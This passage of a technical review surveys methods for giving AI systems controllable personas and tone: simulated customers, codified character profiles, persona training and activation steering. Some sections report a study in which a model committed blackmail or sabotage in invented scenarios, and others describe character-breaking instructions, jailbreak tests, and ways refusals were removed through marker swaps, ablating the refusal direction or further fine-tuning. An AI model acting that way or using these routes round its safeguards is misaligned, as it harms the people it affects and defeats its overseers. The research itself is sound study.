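|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.153 | 0.573 | 0.449 | 0.636 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.483 | 0.593 |
| gpt-4o-realtime (voice) | 0.255 | 0.489 | 0.477 | 0.608 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.236 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.604 | 0.509 | 0.651 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.368 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
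| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | −0.042 | −0.032 | 0.408 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | −0.041 | 0.014 | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.089 | −0.065 | 0.403 | 0.426 |

For the OpenAI and Claude models, the version with rates did clearly better on both measures. Size and capability don't predict the gain. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, improved more than Sonnet, while the scores of Google's models barely changed, whether large or small.

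The results for single features show where the improvement came from.

| Feature | gpt-5-mini, adjectives | gpt-5-mini, rates | Opus 5, adjectives | Opus 5, rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 0.000 | 0.838 | −0.032 | 0.556 |
| Fillers | 0.033 | 0.653 | 0.087 | 0.548 |
| Capitals | −0.126 | 0.493 | 0.106 | 0.533 |
| Hedges | 0.071 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.767 |
| Message length | 0.338 | 0.734 | 0.437 | 0.833 |
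| Politeness | 0.602 | 0.737 | 0.569 | 0.726 |
| Questions | 0.078 | 0.191 | 0.243 | 0.442 |
| Positive or negative wording | 0.229 | 0.260 | 0.400 | 0.667 |

The biggest gains are in habits that a helpful assistant doesn't have, such as writing "lol" or typing in capitals. The conventional description of the Anxious Inquirer has no field for either, so it gives the model no indication of how often the sociolinguist intended them to appear. The version with rates scores higher on adherence partly because it specifies what the program will count, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the customers described with adjectives were less anxious.

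The AUC is a fairer comparison because the fingerprint doesn't use the eight features. It rose by between 0.095 and 0.187 in the six models that improved. Longer conversations are easier to tell apart, so differences in length could have produced this gain, but it remained when Konnelly and colleagues cut every sample to the same length, even at 150 characters.

Questions are an exception, because adherence was low with both descriptions of the Anxious Inquirer even though each gives a level for them. Making a feature countable evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will control it. Perhaps adherence was low because the agent asks most of the questions when someone books an appointment, and the customer mostly answers.

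### Turning a level into an instruction

Konnelly and colleagues tested the effect of the commands by removing the MUST and MUST_NOT block and running gpt-5-mini again. They compared only conversations that had worked in both runs, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Description | Adherence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.181 | 0.453 |
| Rates without commands | 0.489 | 0.518 |
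| Rates with commands | 0.619 | 0.652 |

Without the commands, about 70% of the gain in adherence remained, but only a third of the gain in AUC. The levels alone put the customers in roughly the right order on each feature. Making them sound like different people depended more on the commands, probably because the commands keep the model from returning to its assistant voice. Nobody tested the commands without the levels, so the commands might have achieved much of this alone.

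Rates without commands outperformed adjectives for all five agents. The p-value is 0.031, the lowest this one-sided test can give with that many agents. However, the result comes from only one model, the one with the largest gain in adherence.

PayPal's customer simulator converts numeric trait levels into descriptions. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) give each profile twelve traits, such as patience and assertiveness, with values between 0 and 1. A program adds a little random noise, so that two customers with the same profile differ, and sorts each value into a band. Values below 0.35 are low and values of 0.70 or more are high. The model receives only a stock phrase for the band, not the number. For low assertiveness, the phrase includes "asks permission, hesitant".

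This method uses numbers to select what are still adjectives, and it loses most of the numbers' precision, since patience of 0.36 and 0.69 produce the same words. After some tuning, Khedar and colleagues settled on noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. At 0.05, 12.4% of the opening messages were near-duplicates. At 0.15, nearly a third of the traits landed in a different band from the one specified in the profile, and customers meant to be patient snapped in their first message.

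Khedar and colleagues judged the profiles by how well the agent did in 49,331 conversations. It met the customer's goal 51.2% of the time with budget-conscious customers and 67.0% of the time with the easiest profile. The profiles therefore affect the conversation, but these results can't show whether a customer with an assertive profile wrote assertively. The experiments also don't compare the vector with a one-line description of the customer, the method it is supposed to improve on. People have not yet judged how realistic the customers are.

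### The score of a model that ignores the persona

Shared scenarios can push the AUC below 0.5 even when the personas have no effect. Konnelly and colleagues argue instead that the topic cancels out, because every persona goes through the same scenarios. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how low the AUC can go with their design.

For each agent, eight personas and five scenarios give 40 conversations, which form 780 pairs.

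- Each persona has five conversations, which form 10 pairs, so there are 80 same-persona pairs. None of them shares a scenario.
- The other 700 pairs come from different personas. In each scenario, eight conversations form 28 such pairs, so 140 of the 700 share a scenario.

Now suppose that a model ignores the persona completely. Two of its conversations about changing an appointment will still resemble each other more than either resembles one about a faulty router. Let q be the probability that a pair from the same scenario is more similar than a pair from different scenarios. The AUC compares a random same-persona pair with a random different-persona pair. In 80% of these comparisons neither pair shares a scenario, and the same-persona pair wins half the time. In the other 20% it wins with a probability of only 1 − q. So

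AUC = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

If the topic has no influence, q is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.50. If a shared topic always wins, q is 1 and the AUC is 0.40. A model that ignores its persona can therefore score between 0.40 and 0.50, and all eight AUCs for Google's models fall in that range.

The paper's figures for individual personas fit this explanation. For each persona, Konnelly and colleagues subtract its average similarity to other personas from the average similarity among its own conversations. With rates, the result is negative for all eight personas in all four configurations of Google's models. If a model ignored the persona, the topic alone would make the result negative, because only the comparisons with other personas include shared scenarios. The average for Gemini 3.1 Pro is −0.046. A fifth of the comparisons with other personas share a scenario, so a shared scenario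 would have to raise similarity by 0.046 / 0.2, or 0.23, to produce that average, which is plausible.

Konnelly and colleagues credit more reasoning with a real improvement in Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose AUC with rates rose from 0.423 to 0.482. But adherence stayed near zero, and a model that ignores the persona would show the same rise if its conversations depended less on the topic. For gpt-5-mini, the AUC of 0.449 with adjectives may likewise mean that the eight customers were hardly distinguishable, rather than that each one was oddly inconsistent. Leaving out the 140 pairs that share a scenario would fix this by bringing chance back to 0.5.

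It is still surprising that a model as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro plays an anxious customer and an angry one the same way. Konnelly and colleagues suspect that the cause is how each company trains its models. *TRACER* (2026) offers some support, since its annotators flagged inconsistent personas in 38.4% to 46.2% of samples from Gemini and Doubao models. But a technical fault that kept the persona from reaching Google's models would also explain the figures. Adherence for both fillers and acronyms was zero in all four configurations, whichever description the model received, as it would be if no customer used them. A small blind comparison is evidence against such a fault, since two annotators usually preferred one of the two versions from Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning, and favoured the one with rates. Reading a few transcripts of the Frustrated Complainer would probably settle the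 question.

### The right rate and a natural voice

A model can meet a target without sounding like a person. In the transcripts, the model showed politeness by repeating its thanks, and often showed hesitation by starting a sentence with "um". The counting program can't distinguish that repeated "um" from the varied hesitation of a real caller.

Tau-b also does not penalize exaggeration. If real anxious customers hedge in 30% of their messages and real experts in 5%, a simulator with rates of 95% and 60% could still get a perfect score.

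The levels may also be unrealistic, since a sociolinguist set them by hand instead of measuring real customers. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared the language of simulated and real customers and found that the simulated ones hedged more, used more politeness markers and controlled their emotions better. Real customers were more direct, especially about failed deliveries. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from four countries do the same shopping tasks as simulated customers, and again the simulated customers were more polite. They also asked more questions. Models playing customers are already too polite, so asking for "high" politeness makes them less realistic.

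A developer with real transcripts could measure them first and then set targets based on the results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) defines suitable measures, including the average number of words in a customer's message, the share of messages with three words or fewer, and how much message length varies within a conversation. Another measure is whether any three-word phrase occurs more than five times, which would catch a customer who keeps writing "Thank you so much!"

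The score should then fall when a simulator overshoots as well as when it undershoots. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, do this for a fingerprint test much like the one in *Back in Style*:

similarity to people = 1 − |C<sub>sim</sub> − C<sub>ref</sub>| / C<sub>ref</sub>

Here C measures how easily the test distinguishes between speakers in the simulated conversations (sim) and in human ones (ref). If the human conversations have a C of 0.60, simulators with a C of 0.48 and 0.72 both get a score of 0.80. Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smaller models tested, lost points because its speakers were more recognizable than the human ones.

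Bao and colleagues also report a trade-off between style and natural conversation. Of ten sets of simulated conversations, those from Qwen3 14B came closest to people in how recognizable the speakers were, but ranked ninth for naturalness. Across all ten sets, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.61, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. The naturalness score comes from a program that checks for contradictions and for whether each message follows from the last, so it wouldn't detect a repeated "um". Since both scores measure closeness to people, the correlation can't show that making personas more distinct makes them less natural. The stilted phrases in the transcripts are more direct evidence of that trade-off, though Konnelly and colleagues give no figure for how common they were.

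A repeated phrase is a smaller problem for the support assistant, because nobody expects it to pass for a human. It would still irritate a customer who reads "I understand how frustrating this is" three times in one chat, so any target for warmth should come with a limit on repetition.

### A character written as a program

A rate applies to a whole conversation, but much of a character consists of reactions to particular people or situations: someone may be calm with strangers and short-tempered with relatives. In *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (2025), Peng and Shang write these reactions as code, which they call a Codified Profile.

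1. Split the prose profile into paragraphs.
2. Have a strong model turn each paragraph into a function, a small program that takes a description of the current scene as its input.
3. When a scene arrives, run every function. Where a function needs to know something about the scene, it puts a question to the model playing the character, which answers yes, no or unknown.
4. Collect the statements that the functions return.
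5. Give the scene and those statements to the model, which writes the character's response.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once, before any role-play. For a character X who can't bear insults except from his father, a function might look like this:

```
def parse_by_scene(scene):
    triggered = []
    if check_condition(scene, "Is X being insulted?"):
        if check_condition(scene, "Is the speaker X's father?"):
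            triggered.append("X swallows the insult.")
        else:
            triggered.append("X is furious.")
    return triggered
```

If a stranger mocks X, the model answers yes to the first question and no to the second, and the function returns "X is furious." If nobody insults X, the function returns nothing, and the prompt doesn't mention X's temper. With a prose profile, the whole description is always in the prompt, and the model has to work out which sentence applies.

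The code also has to produce a result in doubtful cases. If the scene doesn't reveal who is speaking, the answer to the second question is "unknown", which Python treats like "no" here, so X gets angry. A careful author might add a separate branch for "unknown".

The model can make errors when it writes the code. Peng and Shang checked 200 functions for each of several types. Where the conditions were one level deep, 94% were correct and complete. With four levels, 75% were, though they had only 16 of those to check. Because each function is separate, a developer can find and repair the faulty one. Peng and Shang automated both steps by having a model compare a wrong prediction with what the character did, pick the function responsible and revise it.

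### How much the code helps

Peng and Shang tested the method on 83 characters from six series, including *A Game of Thrones* and the anime *K-On!*. Llama 3.1 8B read a scene and predicted what the character would do next. GPT-4.1 then compared the prediction with the original story and scored it 100 if the story confirmed it, 0 if the story contradicted it and 50 otherwise.

| What the model received | Main characters | Minor characters |
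|---|---|---|
| The scene only | 64.21 | 64.67 |
| The prose profile | 65.98 | 65.70 |
| Only the relevant paragraphs of the profile | 66.04 | 66.73 |
| The statements returned by the code | 68.38 | 69.87 |

Code profiles scored 2.4 points higher than prose profiles for main characters and 4.2 points higher for minor ones. One step on the scoring scale is worth 50 points, so these gains are equivalent to raising about one scene in 21, or one in 12, by a step. Both are larger than the prose profile's own gain over no profile, which was less than two points. Selecting only the relevant paragraphs of the prose profile gained little over using the full profile, so code does more than hide irrelevant text.

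Much of the benefit may come from the model that wrote the code. GPT-4.1 had already worked out from each profile what the character would do in which circumstances, so the much smaller Llama model only had to answer simple questions and write the response. A fairer test of code against prose would also have GPT-4.1 rewrite each profile as explicit rules in prose. GPT-4.1 also graded the responses, although human judges in a separate comparison preferred the code-based ones too.

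The gain nearly disappears when a stronger model plays the characters. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 in that role. Switching from prose to code raised its scores only from 81.10 to 81.36 for main characters and from 83.22 to 83.82 for minor ones. A strong model may not need the help, but the test left little room for improvement, because GPT-4.1 scored 80.39 for main characters with no profile at all. Peng and Shang had avoided GPT-4 models as players for this reason, after finding that the models had memorized scenes from famous stories. Code might still help a strong model play an obscure or invented character.

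*Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* provides part of the fairer test. Its method extracts rules from the first half of a story and tests them on the second half. Llama 3.1 8B received the same rules in three forms, for characters from eight series and for dialogue from a Japanese franchise about bands.

| Form of the profile | Eight series | Band dialogue |
|---|---|---|
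| Rules run as a program | 61.01 | 79.04 |
| The same rules as if-then sentences | 59.82 | 78.70 |
| The same rules as encyclopedia-style prose | 58.40 | 77.40 |
| Profile written by people | 58.33 | 71.28 |

Running the rules as a program instead of listing them raised the score by 1.2 points for the series and 0.3 for the dialogue. Rewriting the list as prose lowered it by another 1.3 to 1.4 points, but this step also removed most of the "if" and "then" wording, so it probably lost some of the conditions. In the dialogue, replacing the human profile with rules from the story raised the score by about 6 points, even when the rules were in prose. Dialogue is closer to tone than the series is, and there the content of the rules mattered far more than whether a program ran them.

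A function that looks only at the current scene also has no memory. If an agent has just told the Frustrated Complainer to wait for the third time, the anger should still show two messages later. Peng and colleagues therefore add a stored state, such as "calm" or "angry", and have the code update it after each event:

new state = T(current state, event)

With GPT-4.1 as the player, this raised the scores to 82.65 for main characters and 84.60 for minor ones, a larger gain than code without a state produced.

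All these scores measure what a character does or says next, and hardly measure how it sounds. A response in which X storms out would get full marks whether X's sentences were curt or flowery. The function returns "X is furious" and leaves the model to choose how to express it, the same problem the adjectives posed for the simulated customers. A developer who wants to control tone would instead have the function return a checkable instruction, such as "X answers in at most five words."

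Peng and Shang also compared code and prose for individual characters. Leaving out ties, judges preferred code in 81% of scenes for Sansa Stark and 68% for the schemer Littlefinger, but in only 32% for Winry, a warm-hearted mechanic in *Full Metal Alchemist*. Peng and Shang conclude that code suits strategic characters, whose behaviour depends on circumstances, and that prose suits emotionally expressive ones. That is plausible, since Winry is warm in everything she does, whatever the circumstances. But they looked for the pattern after ranking 60 characters, some of whom would end up at the bottom by chance. The ten lowest also include two characters who aren't known for warmth, the villain DIO and Stannis, a stern claimant to the throne.

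### Randomness in the code

People aren't perfectly consistent, and some characters are supposed to be unpredictable. Language models are poor at behaving unpredictably when the instruction is in prose. Peng and Shang described a robot that was supposed to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but with prose instructions it chose rock too often. Another, meant to be cheerful or gloomy equally often, was mostly cheerful, and a third, meant to joke occasionally, joked far more often than that. The model's own word probabilities determine each choice, and telling it to choose evenly doesn't make those probabilities equal.

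Code can make the choice before the model writes anything:

```
mood = random.choice(["X is cheerful.", "X is gloomy."])
triggered.append(mood)
if random.random() < 0.1:
    triggered.append("X adds a joke.")
```

Over many responses, X is now cheerful half the time and jokes about a tenth of the time, if the model follows the statements it receives. A higher temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, also adds variety but makes each response less accurate. When Peng and Shang generated several responses per scene and scored the best one, random choices in the code did better than a higher temperature.

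A developer could use the same device to control the rates in *Back in Style*. Instead of telling the model to hedge at a "medium" rate, a program would decide at random before each message whether it should contain a hedge. If the probability is 0.3 for each message, a customer who writes ten messages would hedge in three on average, and in none about 3% of the time. None of these studies has tried this for tone. The draw also does not depend on the message's subject, so the program would need a condition for that. Otherwise, the customer might put "lol" in a message about a death in the family.

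## Training a persona into the model

Most of the specifications described so far are outside the model, in a prompt or in a program running beside it. A developer can instead change the model's weights until it writes in the persona without instructions. During training, the developer uses the specification to produce examples, comparisons or rewards.

### Four objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example dialogues. For the support assistant, these would be customers' messages paired with warm, brief replies. Training makes each token of those replies more probable. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses this method for personality and emotion, minimising

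L<sub>SFT</sub> = −E [ Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1…t−1</sub>) ]

where x is the customer's message and y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token of the example reply. To save computation, developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss is

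L<sub>DPO</sub> = −E [ log σ( β(d<sub>preferred</sub> − d<sub>rejected</sub>) ) ]

Here d is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as d rises for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If both replies offer the same fix and differ only in tone, the model learns mainly tone. If the warm reply is always longer, the model also learns to write longer replies.

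In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a reward r scores them:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The second term penalizes moving too far from the original model. For the support assistant, r could be a judge's warmth score with a deduction for every word over sixty. This method needs no example replies, but the model learns whatever raises the score, including any stock phrase the judge scores highly.

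Used in this way, each of these methods produces a model with one fixed persona. Attribute-conditioned training keeps the level adjustable by showing the model a set of attribute values v with every example:

L = −E [ Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | v, x, y<sub>1…t−1</sub>) ]

The examples have to include curt replies labelled as curt and warm replies labelled as warm. The developer can then choose v each time the model runs.

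### Levels that stay adjustable

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, proposed attribute conditioning as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they criticized for building in preferences that users can't adjust afterwards. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9, using 48,800 conversations that people had rated.
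2. Use that model to label other dialogues.
3. Train a second model to write each reply from the request and a string such as `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`.
4. Have the second model write new replies at the highest quality setting, label them with the first model, and train on them again.

They tested the toxicity setting on 100 provocative requests. At settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a classifier gave the replies average toxicity scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The scores rise with the setting, but more than half of the increase comes between 0 and 3, so equal increases in the setting do not produce equal increases in measured toxicity.

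The humour demonstration used only two prompts. When asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues suggest this reply could suit a formal chatbot. But a formal assistant can still tell a joke, so the setting changed what the model would do as well as how it sounded.

*HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to the larger Llama 2 70B. *HelpSteer2* (2024) then addressed a weakness in the objective, which teaches the model from labelled replies but never checks whether a new reply matches the requested values. The revised method samples several replies and moves the model towards

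P(y | v, x) ∝ P(y | x) · P(v | x, y)

The last factor is the probability that the label v fits the reply, so replies that miss the requested level get less weight. *Conditioned Language Policy* extends adjustable settings to reward-based training. A single model learns to balance conflicting objectives, and the developer chooses the balance when using the model.

### Trait data from Facebook posts

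Attribute conditioning needs text with reliable labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted trait data based on how people write, instead of descriptions taken from questionnaires. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' Big Five scores. This gave them five "expert" models, one for each trait. To write a dialogue reply, they combined the token scores of an expert and a base model:

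z = z<sub>base</sub> + γ z<sub>expert</sub>

where γ sets the expert's influence. They produced replies at a high and a low level of each trait for 10,000 everyday scenarios, or 100,000 replies in all.

A classifier identified the intended level in 80.4% of posts by the experts, compared with 59.2% of posts by a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier and the experts were trained on the same collection of posts, which gave the experts an advantage.

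Li and colleagues then trained two Llama 3 models on the dialogues. For DPO, the rejected reply was the one at the opposite level. The table shows average questionnaire scores for the 70-billion-parameter model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | BFI, high | BFI, low | IPIP-NEO, high | IPIP-NEO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| SFT | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
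| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting. For this model the advantage is at most 0.3 points and appears only at the low levels, because the prompted scores at the high levels had almost no room to rise. In the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO did slightly worse than prompting at the low levels of the IPIP-NEO. The trained models still received the trait and its level in their instructions, so the experiment compares prompting alone with training plus prompting and cannot show that training makes the prompt unnecessary.

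### A page of prose as the specification

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, removed the prompt. They begin with a "constitution" of about ten first-person sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for a humorous assistant. Training then has three stages.

1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of requests, some of them written to bring out a particular sentence of the constitution. The student model answers the same requests without the constitution.
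2. DPO trains the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own.
3. The student writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts completes the training.

The last stage is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant, for example, explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

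Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas include sarcastic, over-apologetic, poetic and loving assistants, and a deliberately malicious one. In one example, where a user asks where to buy steroids, five of the trained Llama personas decline to help, but one does so with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another with an image of rivers carving stone.

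Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires by measuring which traits a model chooses to express. They gave the model two words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one while answering a real user's request, without saying which. A judge then guessed the choice. They used 25,000 such choices to calculate a chess-style rating for each trait. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the same page of prose gave three different models similar preferences. This method is closer to measuring behaviour than a self-report is, though users rarely offer a model two traits to choose from.

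### Instructions to drop the persona

The main robustness test used 500 requests, each repeated with eight different instructions to break character. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that "feels true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the eleven personas each reply came from. Models with the persona in the system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The classifier recognized the trained models' personas more often on average, and the third training stage improved this further.

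Maiya and colleagues take the result as a sign that training instils the persona more deeply. But the instruction means something different for each kind of model. A prompted persona is role-play, so a model that drops it is doing what the user wants. After training, the persona is the model's default manner, and "your real identity" may well refer to it. The test therefore shows that training changed the default, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show how firmly the model would keep the persona if a user plainly asked for another tone.

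In a second test, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply in its usual voice. The user then said "Tell me more" and a trained model continued. The table shows how well the classifier recognized the persona in the second reply (F1, where 1 is perfect).

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

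The self-written texts evidently help a model return to its persona. This test had no prompted models, so it doesn't show whether a system prompt would have done as well.

A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, also compared replies for coherence. It chose the trained version over the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is not clearly above 50%. The trained models had learned to imitate GLM 4.5 Air's replies, so the judge may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators could make their results circular and recommend adding human raters.

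They also report that training left general ability almost unchanged except in the malicious persona, but some of Qwen's scores changed substantially with benign personas. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona meant to tell hard truths and to 47.4 with the loving one. The standard error is only about 1.2. The same two personas raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by more than ten points. A developer should therefore retest a model's abilities after training even a benign persona.

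### How company documents enter training

Anthropic and OpenAI both use prose documents in training, on a much larger scale, but neither publishes its full method. Anthropic says it uses Claude's constitution "at various stages" of training. Claude uses the constitution to generate data, including texts that explain it, conversations in which it might matter, replies that fit it and rankings of possible replies. The replies could serve as SFT examples and the rankings as preference data. The approach dates back to at least 2024, when an account quoted by Willison (2024) described a "character" variant of Anthropic's earlier training method, in which Claude wrote the users' messages itself.

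Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one also explains the reasons behind them, to help Claude in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues provide some evidence that explaining the reasons helps in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could commit blackmail or sabotage. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to do so lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

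A dataset about a tenth the size, in which Claude advises users on their own dilemmas, worked at least as well. Claude rewrote each reply in it to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19%. In related experiments, the model learned the constitution's contents better from texts about it than from the same information in question-and-answer form, and the improvement in conduct lasted through later reinforcement learning.

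These results support including reasons in training text, but they concern a model's actions rather than its tone. The constitution does describe traits related to tone, such as curiosity, warmth, playful wit and directness, and it lets Claude adapt its manner to the setting. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how much constitution-based data goes into a released model or how training rewards those traits.

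The Model Spec does not specify a training method. OpenAI says that personality, safety boundaries and other aspects of behaviour often need different techniques, but does not name the one it uses for personality. The document usually describes target behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, so a model's tone may not match it yet.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured this gap with 596 short conversations. In one, the developer limits a bot to answering with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies with the Model Spec in its context. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The newer models are also more capable, and the document changed after OpenAI trained the older ones, so the increase can't show how much training on the Model Spec contributed.

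### Starting in pretraining

All the methods above start with a model that has already learned to imitate many writers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) introduces the persona earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text. A generator reads a constitution and the first part of a document, then writes a short first-person comment on that part. The researchers insert the comment into the document after a marker that also opens the assistant's turn in later chats. They added comments to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. The comments average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the training text.

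The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. They included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and never for the rest. They then gave all the models the same chat training, with replies written in the persona. In the larger models, early exposure gave the best results on questions about the constitution. It also lowered the rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with late exposure. In the smaller models, that difference was only about 4 points. Late exposure was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

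The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the replies in the chat training were written in the same persona as the comments. In another experiment, the researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Some of the persona had evidently carried over from pretraining, because the model with early exposure still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without the comments never cited them.

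Minder and colleagues tested how well the persona survives in three ways.

- They replaced the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Refusals of harmful requests broke down in all the models, but the values measured by the multiple-choice questions barely changed.
- They removed the internal direction associated with refusing. Refusals broke down again and the measured values weakened, but the models with early exposure kept their lead.
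- They trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Values weakened in every model, and the success rate of a set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data largely reversed the damage.

"Persona" here mainly means a set of values. The evaluations measured the probabilities a model assigned to fixed answers, partly because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The evaluations therefore don't show whether pretraining can also give a model a lasting tone.

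Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use pretraining to build in controls instead of a particular character. An ordinary model has to infer the kind of text it is continuing from the text itself:

p(next token | text) = Σ<sub>f</sub> p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

Here the feature f could be "Wikipedia" or "Reddit". A user who adds a few Reddit-like sentences raises p(Reddit | text) and so changes the style of the output. Castillo and colleagues supply f separately from the text. During pretraining, their model receives a list of which features, from a vocabulary of 844, are present in or absent from the next passage. The list comes through a separate channel, so the text cannot change it. When using the model, a developer can describe the desired quality in one sentence, and a small program converts that description into feature values.

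They compared this model with Pythia 2.8B, which they fine-tuned to follow either a prose instruction or a SteerLM-style list of features and levels. Two kinds of attacker then looked for wording that, when added to the user's message, would cancel the requested quality.

| Model and control | Effect remaining after a prompt search | Qualities cancelled by a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, set from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
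| Separate channel, set from one sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Fine-tuned to follow prose | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Fine-tuned to follow a list of levels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

The last two rows compare prose with structure in training. Prose had the stronger effect before the attacks and held up better against the prompt search, but it lost a larger share of its qualities to the trained attacker. Castillo and colleagues say that the comparison favours the prose version, so neither format is clearly better. The qualities were general concepts, not personas, and the result may not carry over to tone.

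### What training buys and what it costs

Training a persona into the model frees space in the prompt. A 400-token persona description adds 400 million tokens of processing over a million messages, though caching can make them cheaper. The models in *Open Character Training* stayed in character without a description. Those in *BIG5-CHAT* still needed a short instruction, and attribute conditioning always needs the attribute values.

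Training also makes the persona persist when a conversation starts in another voice or a user tries to break the role-play. The trained persona isn't permanent, though, as the chemistry experiment shows. A developer who trains a persona and later fine-tunes the model on product manuals would need to test the persona again and perhaps mix some of the original examples into the new data.

The main burden is producing the data. *Open Character Training* needed 12,000 self-written texts for each combination of persona and model, in addition to the preference pairs. Controls built in during pretraining require far more resources. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

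Changing a trained persona is also slower than editing a prompt, where a developer can see the result at once. Maiya and colleagues refined their constitutions by testing early models, and each revision required another round of training. Each adapter is also specific to one model, so their eleven personas on three models required 33 sets of trained weights. SteerLM can change an attribute's level without retraining, but it must be retrained to add an attribute that nobody labelled.

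A persona that survives attempts to remove it may also be harder for users to adjust. OpenAI treats tone as a default that users can override, and a customer who writes "please stop joking, my father has just died" should get a serious reply. *Open Character Training* did not test this, since all eight of its instructions were attempts to break character. A developer could add such requests to the test and count how often the trained model complies, and how often it keeps its persona when no one asks it to change.

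## Prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering compared

Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while writing, without changing the prompt or the weights. The developer sets the size of the change directly, so the strength of a trait doesn't depend on how the model responds to a word like "very" in a prompt.

### How a persona vector works

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen 2.5 7B. Between layers, a list of several thousand numbers represents the token and its context. This list is the activation, h. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a widely used recipe for steering it in *Persona Vectors* (2025):

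1. Write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, and the other discourages it.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

v = h̄(trait shown) − h̄(trait not shown)

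Because both groups of replies answer the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out. Any other consistent difference between the groups, such as length, stays in the vector.

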